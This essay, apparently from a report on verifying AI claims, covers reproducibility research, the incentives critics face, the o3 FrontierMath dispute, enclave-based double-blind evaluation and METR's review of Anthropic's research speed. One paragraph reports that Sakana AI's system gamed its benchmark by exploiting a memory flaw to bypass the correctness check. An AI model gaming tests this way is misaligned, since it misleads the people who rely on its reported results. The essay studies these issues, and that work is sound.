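Chip designers decide where to put a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory called macros, before they place millions of logic cells around them and wire everything together. In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in Nature. They reported that Google's system could place the macros in under six hours, with results better than or comparable to those of human experts on every key measure, including power use, speed and area. Google had used the system in designing its own AI chips, called TPUs.

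The system learned by trial and error. It put the macros on a grid one at a time, a simpler program then placed the cells, and the system received a score that combined the estimated length of the wires, how crowded they were, and how tightly the cells were packed. The score stood in for the quality of the finished chip, which takes much longer to work out. Before using the system on a new design, Google trained it on other parts of the company's chips, a step called pre-training. This step was central to the paper's claim because it was supposed to let the system improve with experience, as a human designer does.

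Google's evidence came from its TPU designs, which are trade secrets. In January 2022 it released code under the name Circuit Training, with Ariane, an openly available processor design, as an example. It kept the TPU designs and the pre-trained system to itself, and released some components, including the one that calculated the score, only as compiled software that outsiders could run but not read. Anyone could recompute METR's chart from METR's own results, but Google's release contained a method and none of the designs behind its claim.

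A team at the University of California, San Diego, worked out how the hidden components behaved, wrote open versions of them, and assembled test designs that anyone could use. One member, Andrew Kahng, had written the favourable commentary that Nature printed alongside the original paper. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports differences between the Nature paper and the released code. In particular, the code used the positions that a commercial design tool had already given the cells, and the layouts got worse when the team removed this information.

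They then compared Google's method with other ways of producing a layout. One was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early on, it also accepts some that don't, so that it does not get stuck. Simulated annealing usually scored better than Google's method on the measure Google had designed. Human experts and a commercial tool also did better on most of the finished layouts. In September 2023 Nature attached a warning to the paper that critics had questioned its performance claims, and Kahng retracted his commentary.

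In 2022, another group of Google researchers argued in *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* that simpler methods could match the published one. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards.

### The quarrel over missing practice

Google answered in full in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*, by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean. The paper said the San Diego team had not tested the method described in the Nature paper. According to Google, the team had skipped pre-training and had used 26 of the programs that gather experience for the system instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. It had also stopped training too early and tested designs for older manufacturing processes than those in the Nature paper. Google reported that its own rerun without the cell positions had shown no loss of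 quality, and pointed out that it had kept using the system in later generations of TPU.

The complaint about pre-training is correct in principle. If the system's quality depends on pre-training, a test without it can't show that the system is bad. But the San Diego team couldn't include pre-training, because Google had published neither the chip designs it used for this step nor the pre-trained system. Google's notes to the released code had also said that, on Ariane, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the pre-trained results in the paper, so a reader in 2022 could fairly have concluded that pre-training was not essential. Under the weak form of the critics' view, Google loses this point because it had withheld what the team needed to test the system with pre-training.

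The complaint about computing power is stronger, since the paper had described the resources Google used and the team could in principle have rented more. Experiments could measure how much difference this made, but for a long time each side argued about the other's setup, an example of the experimenters' regress. Google's use of the tool in later TPUs is also some evidence, since engineers with deadlines would probably drop a tool that made their chips worse. It shows that the tool is useful at Google, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool beats simulated annealing or a commercial program on the same designs.

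In 2024 Google narrowed the gap by releasing a version of the system pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. That September, Nature published an addendum from the authors and did not retract the paper. Outsiders can start from the pre-trained version, but they still can't repeat the pre-training or find out how the result depends on the designs Google chose for it.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) moved to test designs for a more advanced manufacturing process, which answered one of Google's objections, and compared the updated code with a stronger version of simulated annealing. Simulated annealing and the commercial tool again gave better results overall than Google's method. This makes it hard to believe that the method is generally better than the alternatives, at least for outsiders who use what Google has released. It does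 not settle whether the method beat human experts on the 2021 TPU designs, because nobody outside Google has those designs.

### Which checks the releases allowed

| Check | METR's time horizons | Google's chip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction: same data, same analysis | Outsiders did it repeatedly | Only Google could do it for the published results |
| Reanalysis: same data, other methods | Outsiders did it, but lacked details of the human times | Only Google could do it for the TPU designs |
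| Replication: new data or a new run | Needs METR's private tasks, or money for new tasks and new baseliners | Outsiders did it on other designs, at first without pre-training |
| Validity: does the measure match the headline? | Outsiders could criticise the human times but not correct them | Outsiders could compare Google's score with finished layouts on open designs |

METR's release did what supporters of open code expect. Within months, outsiders with little more than a laptop and some free evenings showed that the choice of curve does not create the trend, and they produced better curves than METR's. The remaining dispute is about the data fed into the code, specifically how long skilled people take to complete long tasks. METR could reduce it cheaply by publishing a fuller, anonymized record of its baseliners' attempts, and at greater expense by hiring more engineers to attempt the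 tasks that have only estimated times.

Checking Google's release was a different kind of task and took much more work. The San Diego team had to write software and build test designs before it could check anything, and Google could then say that the team had checked something else. The decisive comparison would have been to run simulated annealing and a commercial tool on the TPU designs, under rules that both sides had accepted. Google could have done this at any time, or let an outside evaluator do it in confidence and publish only the scores. Releasing more code would not have replaced that comparison, because the 2021 result did not depend mainly on the code.

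## Whether critics check published work, and whether it matters when they do

Relying on critics to verify claims works only if they check the work and other people change their minds when critics find a problem. METR's chart and Google's chip paper attracted determined critics, but both were famous. The best evidence about ordinary published work comes from the social sciences, where researchers have counted how often scholars check each other's work and studied what happens afterwards.

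### What happens when someone tries

The largest test of whether outsiders can reproduce published results was part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Researchers had shared their data for 146 of these papers (24%). For another 37, the team found the underlying sources, such as government statistics, and rebuilt the dataset from the paper's description.

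Analysts then tried to reproduce the published numbers. A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every figure matched, and as approximately reproduced if every figure came within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect.

| What the authors shared | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
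| Data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data only | 73% | 43% |
| Neither, so the team rebuilt the data | 38% | 11% |

The top and bottom rows are published figures from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose other figures differ from the published ones by up to three points. That row covers only about 22 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 89%, rather than the 73% shown.

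When authors shared both files, analysts reproduced 63% of the papers by doing little more than running the code. Most attempts failed when authors shared neither, but such a failure is weak evidence against the original claim. Western University of Health Sciences' *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* lists other possible causes, including an incomplete description, a mistake by the analyst and a different computing environment. A claimant could blame any of these, which is how the experimenters' regress begins.

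The table shows how much a critic depends on the files. It doesn't prove that sharing files makes results more accurate, because careful researchers may be both more willing to share and less likely to make mistakes. Most AI launch posts would leave a critic worse off than the bottom row, since nobody outside the invented laboratory could rebuild its 600 test results from public sources.

Even a successful reproduction can miss serious errors, because rerunning faulty code can produce the same wrong number that was published. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 recent papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They could reproduce 85% of the results, yet they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. The severe errors included duplicating observations on a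 large scale and mislabelling who received the treatment being studied.

### How rarely anyone tries

Estimates of how often economists check each other's work run from 0.1% to 60%, a difference that Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, trace to definitions of a check. The 60% is the share of 70 papers in one volume of the American Economic Review that later papers had replicated, extended or tested for robustness. It includes a study of water-saving technology in India as a replication of a study of pineapple farmers' use of fertiliser in Ghana. The 0.1% is the share of papers in 50 leading journals over four decades that were replications.

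Ankel-Peters and colleagues prefer a test closer to the work of verification, counting a paper only if it directly challenges an earlier empirical study and addresses that study in its title or abstract. Of 29,682 papers in the 50 leading economics journals between 2010 and 2020, 259 (0.9%) met this test. Including unpublished checks would raise the figure, but other readers don't benefit when a critic finds nothing wrong and tells nobody.

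Economists have good reasons not to check each other's published work. Comments on other papers fell from more than a tenth of the papers in the American Economic Review in the 1980s to 2% to 3% in recent years. For *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) asked people who had edited the journal since 1985 why. Orley Ashenfelter thought that comments count for less than other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt said that a critic can expect a reply and then months of argument with the original authors. Those authors are usually more senior than their critics, so a young economist may also worry about offending someone who will later judge their work.

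The rewards for checking a paper also depend on what the check finds. In *Incentives for Replication in Economics* (2017), Galiani, Gertler and Romero surveyed journal editors. Almost all said they would in principle publish a replication that overturned an original result, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it. Galiani and colleagues call this "overturn bias". It gives a replicator who finds a paper sound a reason to present a debatable choice as a mistake. They expect it to produce false accusations as well as missing confirmations.

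Overturning a result doesn't guarantee publication either. When three researchers found major errors in a 2018 Health Affairs article, a senior editor told them that the journal does not publish replications, even when they identify errors, according to the Good Science Project. AI research has the same problem. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a study and could not match its results. A journal rejected her paper because it lacked novelty.

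### Whether anyone listens

The American Economic Review published 56 comments between 2010 and 2020. On average, other researchers have since cited each comment about seven times a year and each criticized paper 74 times a year. Ankel-Peters and colleagues saw no fall in citations to the original papers after a comment appeared, even when they thought every later author ought to cite the comment. Authors in three leading journals mentioned the comment only slightly more often, in 41 of 205 references to the original papers.

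It may sometimes be reasonable to keep citing a paper after it has been criticized. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed people on both sides, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood, and researchers should not abandon a paper over a disputed point. But Coupé and Reed (2022) compared replicated studies with thousands of similar studies that nobody had replicated, and also found no sign that a negative replication reduced citations.

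Two studies suggest that psychology articles lose few citations after a failed replication. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles from 2008 that a large project had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample of 228 failures and estimated a decline of 14% over 14 years. The first study probably missed a real effect because its sample was smaller.

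A failed replication reduces a paper's citations by a seventh, much less than the evidence justifies. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate, based on psychology replications, that the typical hypothesis had a 56% chance of being true before replication. A successful replication should raise that to 98%, and a failed one should lower it to 6%. Citations don't measure belief exactly, since some authors cite a paper to criticise it, but a fall from 56% to 6% should still reduce them by more than that.

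People who argue that claimants should verify first often say that corrections reach fewer people than headlines, and these studies support them, at least among academics. Corrections probably have even more trouble reaching the audience for an AI launch post. An economist who cites a paper can search for comments on it, but an investor who remembers "60%" from a news story isn't in the habit of checking and has no obvious place to look.

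### A critic's sums

An example shows why a sensible critic might leave a doubtful claim alone. An early-career researcher is considering whether to check the invented laboratory's 60% figure, and the laboratory has released every file. As before, the figure has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and a critic who looks has an 80% chance of finding the error if it exists. The researcher's chance of finding an error, *p*, is therefore 24%.

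The work takes 13 days, which is the average time that Brodeur and colleagues' teams spent on a paper. At $460 a day, that comes to about $6,000. Suppose that overturning the figure would be worth $15,000 to the researcher in career terms, through a publication and some attention, and that confirming it would be worth $500. Then

expected net gain = *p* × (reward for overturning) + (1 − *p*) × (reward for confirming) − cost

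= 0.24 × $15,000 + 0.76 × $500 − $6,000 = −$2,020

The researcher would lose about $2,000 by checking the claim, so they do something else. But knowing the answer would save the 200 companies thinking of buying the model a total of $200,000.

The check is worth doing only if *p* is above about 38%, which means the researcher must already think there is at least a 47% chance that the figure is wrong. Such critics look mainly at claims they already doubt, so a claim that seems plausible can stand unexamined for years. This is another reason to treat a lack of criticism as weak evidence that a claim is correct.

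The result changes if the claim is famous or the check is cheap. If the claim is famous enough that overturning it is worth $40,000, the same check has an expected gain of about $4,000. If the test takes one evening and costs $200, even a critic who is sure the claim is true gains by running it, because a confirmation is worth $500.

### Schemes that change the rewards

Several organisations have tried to make checking worthwhile, and they differ in whom they pay and whether the payment depends on the result.

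The Institute for Replication, which Abel Brodeur runs, holds one-day "replication games" for small teams of researchers from the same field. It sends each team a list of about five papers three weeks ahead. The team picks one, reads the code before the event, and writes a report afterward. Participants become co-authors of the Institute's combined papers regardless of what they find. The Institute tells teams that their aim is not to show that a paper fails, and only 3.6% of teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted its main results.

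By late 2025 the Institute had run 80 events with more than 3,500 researchers. At five to a team, that is roughly 700 papers, compared with the 259 published challenges that Ankel-Peters and colleagues found in eleven years. More experienced teams found more results that did not survive reanalysis, so a less experienced team's approval is weaker evidence. The Institute sends each report to the original authors before publishing it, and about 95% of them responded. Some disagreement remained afterwards over only 23% of the papers, which suggests that many disputes between critics and authors come from misunderstandings that a few emails can fix.

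The same format would work for AI claims that come with transcripts. Fifty researchers could each read 12 of the hypothetical laboratory's 600 transcripts in a day and mark every pass the model had not earned.

Some journals check papers before publication. The American Economic Association, which publishes the American Economic Review, has required authors to share data since 2005. In 2018 it appointed a data editor to rerun the analysis in every accepted paper. In the 12 journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with a package of data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% by 2021. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the rise came in the first year.

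A data editor avoids the critic's problem by checking every paper and earning the same salary whatever the check finds. But the editor only confirms that the code produces the published numbers. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in a quarter of the studies, even though most of the 12 journals had a data editor at the time. Launch posts have no such editor, so somebody would have to create the position, perhaps at a conference or inside a body like the nonprofit evaluators that the May 2026 proposal describes.

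Software companies have long paid bounties to people who find security flaws. The psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern applied the idea to published research in a programme called ERROR. It pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs for examining a paper and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on how serious they are. Authors also receive a small payment for taking part. The budget of 250,000 francs was meant to cover about 100 papers over four years.

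If we count a franc as a dollar, ERROR's full payments would add $1,000 + 0.24 × $2,500 = $1,600 to the researcher's expected gain in the example, reducing the expected loss to $420. They would also widen the gap between the rewards for overturning the figure and confirming it, from $14,500 to $17,000. A flat fee of $2,100 would cover the researcher's costs without adding to overturn bias. Bonuses make more sense for indisputable faults, such as a duplicated row of data, than for matters of judgement, and somebody other than the reviewer should decide how serious an error is.

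ERROR also needs the authors' cooperation, so a laboratory that suspected its 60% figure would fail a check could decline to take part. A public list of those who declined would help, since refusal is weak evidence against a claim.

The Unjournal, a nonprofit, commissions specialists to review working papers, mostly in economics and social policy, and publishes the reviews with numerical ratings. It pays each reviewer a few hundred dollars, which a single worried buyer of an AI system could also afford. It doesn't run a journal, so it has no need to favor surprising results, and it can choose papers that matter for decisions without waiting for authors to submit them. Its reviewers mainly read the work and seldom rerun it, so the method is better for judging validity, such as whether the invented laboratory's tasks deserve the word "expert", than for finding errors in code.

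Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, which rarely have a place for papers that only correct other papers. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. They included a sample submission that disputes a paper selected for a talk that year at ICLR, a leading conference.

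A track like this would have given Mitchell's paper a venue. In the example, it would make the researcher's reward for overturning a claim larger and more certain. Its name is a weakness, though, because researchers who set out to refute a claim and end up confirming it might have nothing to submit. A track could avoid this by accepting work before the result is known or by reserving a fixed share of places for confirmations.

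None of these schemes does much to make people pay attention to criticism. The easiest remedy is to show the criticism where the claim appears. A conference could list critiques on the paper's page, and a laboratory could link to them from its launch post, although few companies will do that unless customers or regulators ask.

### Two AI claims that critics tested within days

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI system could write code that ran common machine-learning operations on Nvidia chips 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. It released the code, and within about a day users on X had run some of it and reported that it was slower, in one case by a factor of three. Sakana then conceded that its system had cheated. The system had found a flaw in how the testing program handled memory that let some of its code avoid the check for correct answers.

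In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, reported that its agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, with more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive said that the browser "kind of" worked. Programmers who downloaded the code within the next few days found that it would not compile and that it used existing open-source components, including some from the browser engine Servo, which made "from scratch" hard to defend. Cursor soon repaired the build, and outsiders who then tried it could open real web pages, with visible faults. The achievement was therefore partly real, and the critics' work produced a better description of it than either "from scratch" or "doesn't compile".

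These cases are the best argument for leaving the checking to critics. Nobody had to pay an evaluator, and the corrections came faster than a conference could have arranged a review. But they are a biased sample of AI claims, because they had nearly everything that makes checking worthwhile. Both companies had released their code. A stranger could test the claims in an evening by timing a program or trying to compile one, and the result was obvious. The claims were also famous, so the first person to refute them could expect a large audience.

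The two cases are also memorable because they went wrong. If the browser had compiled at the first attempt, few people would have read the programmer's post confirming it, and the case would not appear in discussions like this one. Nobody has counted the AI companies that released code that week and attracted no critics, so we can't estimate from these two cases how often critics check.

Errors that are harder to find last longer. METR's unintended penalty on steep slopes remained in public code for almost a year, although METR's chart was at least as famous as Cursor's browser. The program ran normally, so finding the error required reading the fitting procedure closely.

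### How far AI reviewers change this

AI systems that look for errors could make it more worthwhile for critics to check published work by cutting the cost. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), two economists at the University of Zurich, had used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies around the world and could not afford to review them all by hand. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they classified the errors that such papers can contain and built a benchmark to measure how many of those errors an AI reviewer detects.

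At the start of 2025, the first reasoning models caught about 30% of errors. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July 2026. The lowest price at which a reviewer could catch half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

Suppose an AI reviewer reduces the cost of checking the invented laboratory's files from $6,000 to $300, most of which pays for a person to verify the reviewer's findings. The researcher's expected gain is then about $3,700. Even confirming the claim is worth $500, more than the check costs, so the check is worthwhile whatever the researcher expects to find. Critics would then have a reason to examine ordinary claims as well as the ones they already distrust.

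The 99% figure comes from papers with a single known error, and the reviewers caught a smaller share when a paper contained several. This matters because some of the studies that Brodeur and colleagues examined had more than one coding error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person could safely skip a paper.

False alarms matter too, because the 99% counts only the errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 claims, of which 250 contain a serious error. At 99% it would find about 248 of them. If it also flagged one sound claim in ten, it would wrongly accuse 75 claimants, and people would have to read 323 reports to find the real errors. That is still far less work than reading 1,000 papers. It would not have worked as recently as May 2025. The best model in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*,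 a benchmark of real errors in scientific manuscripts, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct, or about 15 false alarms for every genuine error.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and a leading machine-learning journal. The checker found objective mistakes, some serious enough to affect how readers should interpret the results, and proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. A conference could send authors a list of such mistakes before publication, as data editors do with code that fails to run.

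Predicting whether a finding will hold up in new data is harder than finding a mistake in a file. SCORE tested three automated methods for making these predictions, and none was consistently accurate, while groups of people were right about three-quarters of the time. Those methods come from a project that began in 2019, so today's models may do better.

Cheap automated reviewers could also burden claimants, because a critic can now generate 50 objections in a few minutes that a small safety organisation may need weeks to answer. Under the weak form of the critics' view, the organisation may set aside any untested objection that a machine could have tested for a few dollars.

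The system with the best score in the Zurich benchmark comes from OpenAI, which also publishes headline claims. There is no evidence that the system reviews OpenAI's claims more leniently, but a critic can cheaply guard against the possibility by running reviewers from two or three competing companies, or a reviewer with downloadable weights.

The fall in cost also helps the claimant. The invented laboratory can run the same reviewer over its own 600 transcripts before the press office writes anything, without releasing any files. That weakens its excuse for publishing a careless figure. But this internal review gives outsiders no reason to believe the result, because they can't tell whether the laboratory ran the reviewer, what it reported, or which files it checked.

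## Claims about systems that outsiders cannot run

A laboratory can answer doubts about an internal review by showing people the files, but doubts are harder to answer when outsiders cannot run the model. Critics who have only the scoring script and the recorded results can recompute the score and look for other ways to count it, but they cannot run new tests. Supporters of outside evaluation think the laboratory should give a few trusted people access to the model, while supporters of the claimant-first view think it should make more limited claims.

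### Four levels of access

If the invented laboratory had published its model's weights along with the 60% figure, outsiders could replicate the result. But they couldn't rule out that the model had seen the tasks in training unless the laboratory had also published its training data.

If the laboratory sells access to the model but keeps the weights, outsiders can test only the version on sale, which may not be the version that scored 60%. Every question they ask also passes through the laboratory's servers, so the laboratory may learn what is in a secret test.

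If a model is unreleased, outsiders see only the scores and transcripts the laboratory chooses to share. Evaluators the laboratory invites can do more, but the laboratory sets the terms.

Access to a model's weights would not be enough to verify some claims. "AI has doubled the speed of our research", for example, is a claim about a company, including its staff, experiments and computing budget. Running the model wouldn't test it, because the evidence is in the company's records.

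A claim can move between levels when a company releases a model. Outsiders can then run a system, though not always the one the claim was about.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and said it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The public could not use o3 until 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch reported that the released model scored about 10%.

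OpenAI's figure works out to about 45 of 180 problems (25%), with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Epoch's works out to about 29 of 290 (10%), with a margin of roughly three and a half points. The gap is too large to be chance, but Epoch had not repeated OpenAI's test.

An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released o3 for cost and speed in everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

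The amount of computing probably differed too. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, had said in the December broadcast that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more work on each problem. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found, but people repeated the 25%.

Epoch's question set was newer and longer than OpenAI's, which may have made it harder. But if the new set contained all the old problems, this can't fully explain Epoch's lower score. A model that solved the same 45 old problems and failed every added one would still have scored 16%.

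Epoch's test showed buyers what they were getting. It neither confirmed nor refuted the December figure, because Epoch did not have the December system.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch acknowledged this only on the day OpenAI announced o3, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known. Epoch later apologised for not being more open and said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, while Epoch held back the rest, and OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on those it could see. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

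OpenAI had funded the test, held most of the answers and ran the model itself. That was a poor arrangement for a headline claim, even though nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise.

Models have since largely solved FrontierMath, with a best score of 94% by September, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Whether o3 deserved its 25% is now a historical question, but people who planned around that figure in early 2025 waited four months for a check, which was done on a different model.

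### A test that neither side could see

A company invites suspicion when it tests its own model and has access to the questions, but the alternatives have usually been unattractive. Either the evaluator sends its questions to the company's servers, where the company could in principle read them, or the company gives the evaluator its model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al., 2026) reports no known case in which a company gave an outside evaluator a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

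In August 2026, Google DeepMind and AVERI, the auditing institute behind the four assurance levels, reported a way round this. They tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while keeping the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from AVERI. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, which had kept some of the test's questions in reserve.

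The run took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Google DeepMind and AVERI submitted the code they wanted to run, using PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined.
2. Each side had to approve the code, and the enclave would run nothing until both had done so.
3. The hardware attested to what was on the machine. It measured the software and produced a signed report, which showed whether the software was what the two sides had approved.
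4. Google DeepMind's weights and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
6. The answers came out encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade them.

Enclaves normally protect one customer from the company that owns the computer, but this one also had to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues compare the task to an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires can agree on a simple program, read every line of it, and run it on a machine they both trust to get the answer.

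The puzzle assumes that both sides can read the program, but Google's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may too. The solution in *Double Blind Evals* is to break the code into pieces too basic to contain a secret, and to let each side hide how it has combined them. A hidden section may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, because that code cannot send the evaluator's questions out.

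The pilot fell short of this design. Google could not rebuild the whole model from openly available parts, so some secret code remained, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and went ahead, relying on Google's word for those sections.

The verification also depended partly on Google, because the enclave ran in Google's cloud and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. Outsiders had validated how Google builds the underlying operating system, but they cannot rebuild it to compare, because each build uses Google's private keys. This matters little if the worry is that test questions will accidentally leak into training data. But a company determined to cheat would have more room to do so in its own data centre, so an enclave run by somebody else, with hardware from a third company, would be more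 convincing.

Attestation also covers only what happens inside the enclave. It can show which software ran, but a company could load stronger weights than the ones it sells. An auditor would have to compare the two sets of weights separately, as AVERI's second assurance level requires.

In the pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini and published no score, according to MINT Research's digest of AI news. The public did learn how the method works. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content. The evaluator and the developer agree in advance who receives the results, so they could agree to make a launch score public.

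An earlier trial had been much further from practical use. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried the software in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and a sample of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot protected assets that both sides wanted to keep secret, but its model, which Google had been selling for about a year, was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The largest models run on many processors at once, and Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next goal.

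Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The chipmaker Nvidia found that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. A company could probably reuse much of that work at its next launch. If something like this had existed for large models in December 2024, Epoch could have tested the original o3 on new problems that OpenAI had never seen.

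### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An enclave can prevent cheating on a test, but it cannot show how fast a company's research is going. In 2026 Anthropic published several figures suggesting that its AI had made its staff much more productive, and outsiders struggled to interpret them.

By one figure, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what this implied about researchers' total output. In every model, output more than doubled if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, since AI may write longer code than people do. Kwa also noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

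Staff surveys were also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a survey result showing a fourfold productivity gain and suggested that an outside party interview the staff instead. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

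METR then had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly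 two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but only people who had seen the private report could know how close it was to being false.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

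Most of the published support comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. This score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

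Internal data mattered even to this public part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise the old rate of progress. Scores from models that Anthropic had used internally but never released made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR worked from Anthropic's scores for those models and neither ran them nor asked to, so it examined the company's evidence without replicating it.

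According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason for redacting them, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

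The cost of the redactions is easiest to see in a dispute about causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

A company whose researchers become twice as productive has good reason to buy them twice the computing, since their new ideas would otherwise have to wait for computing time. If both double, progress doubles, but computing accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Hiring accounts for some of the rest, so AI's share is less than 55%.

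Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the computing because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit the gain to either the computing or the AI. The rest is a factual question about what Anthropic did. Tadepalli describes what it had an incentive to do, but its records would show what it did. Unlike Tadepalli, METR saw figures for computing.

Several things count in favour of trusting METR. It published its disagreement with Anthropic's August report, stated where redactions affected its findings, and listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. However, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cause it to lose future access. Midway, Anthropic also dropped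 a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and the result would have been one of the more revealing ones.

METR's verdict is much better evidence than Anthropic's own, but it is still one team's reading of ambiguous data. A second evaluator could read the same files under the same terms and report only its own estimate. If it also estimated about two, readers would know the figure did not depend on METR's outlook, and Anthropic would have disclosed nothing more. Mowshowitz endorses a stronger remedy, a subpoena from Congress, which would let lawmakers see what the public can't.

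According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The report omits the claim's restriction to well-specified tasks and its range of 1.3 to 3.

### Claims that carry their own proof

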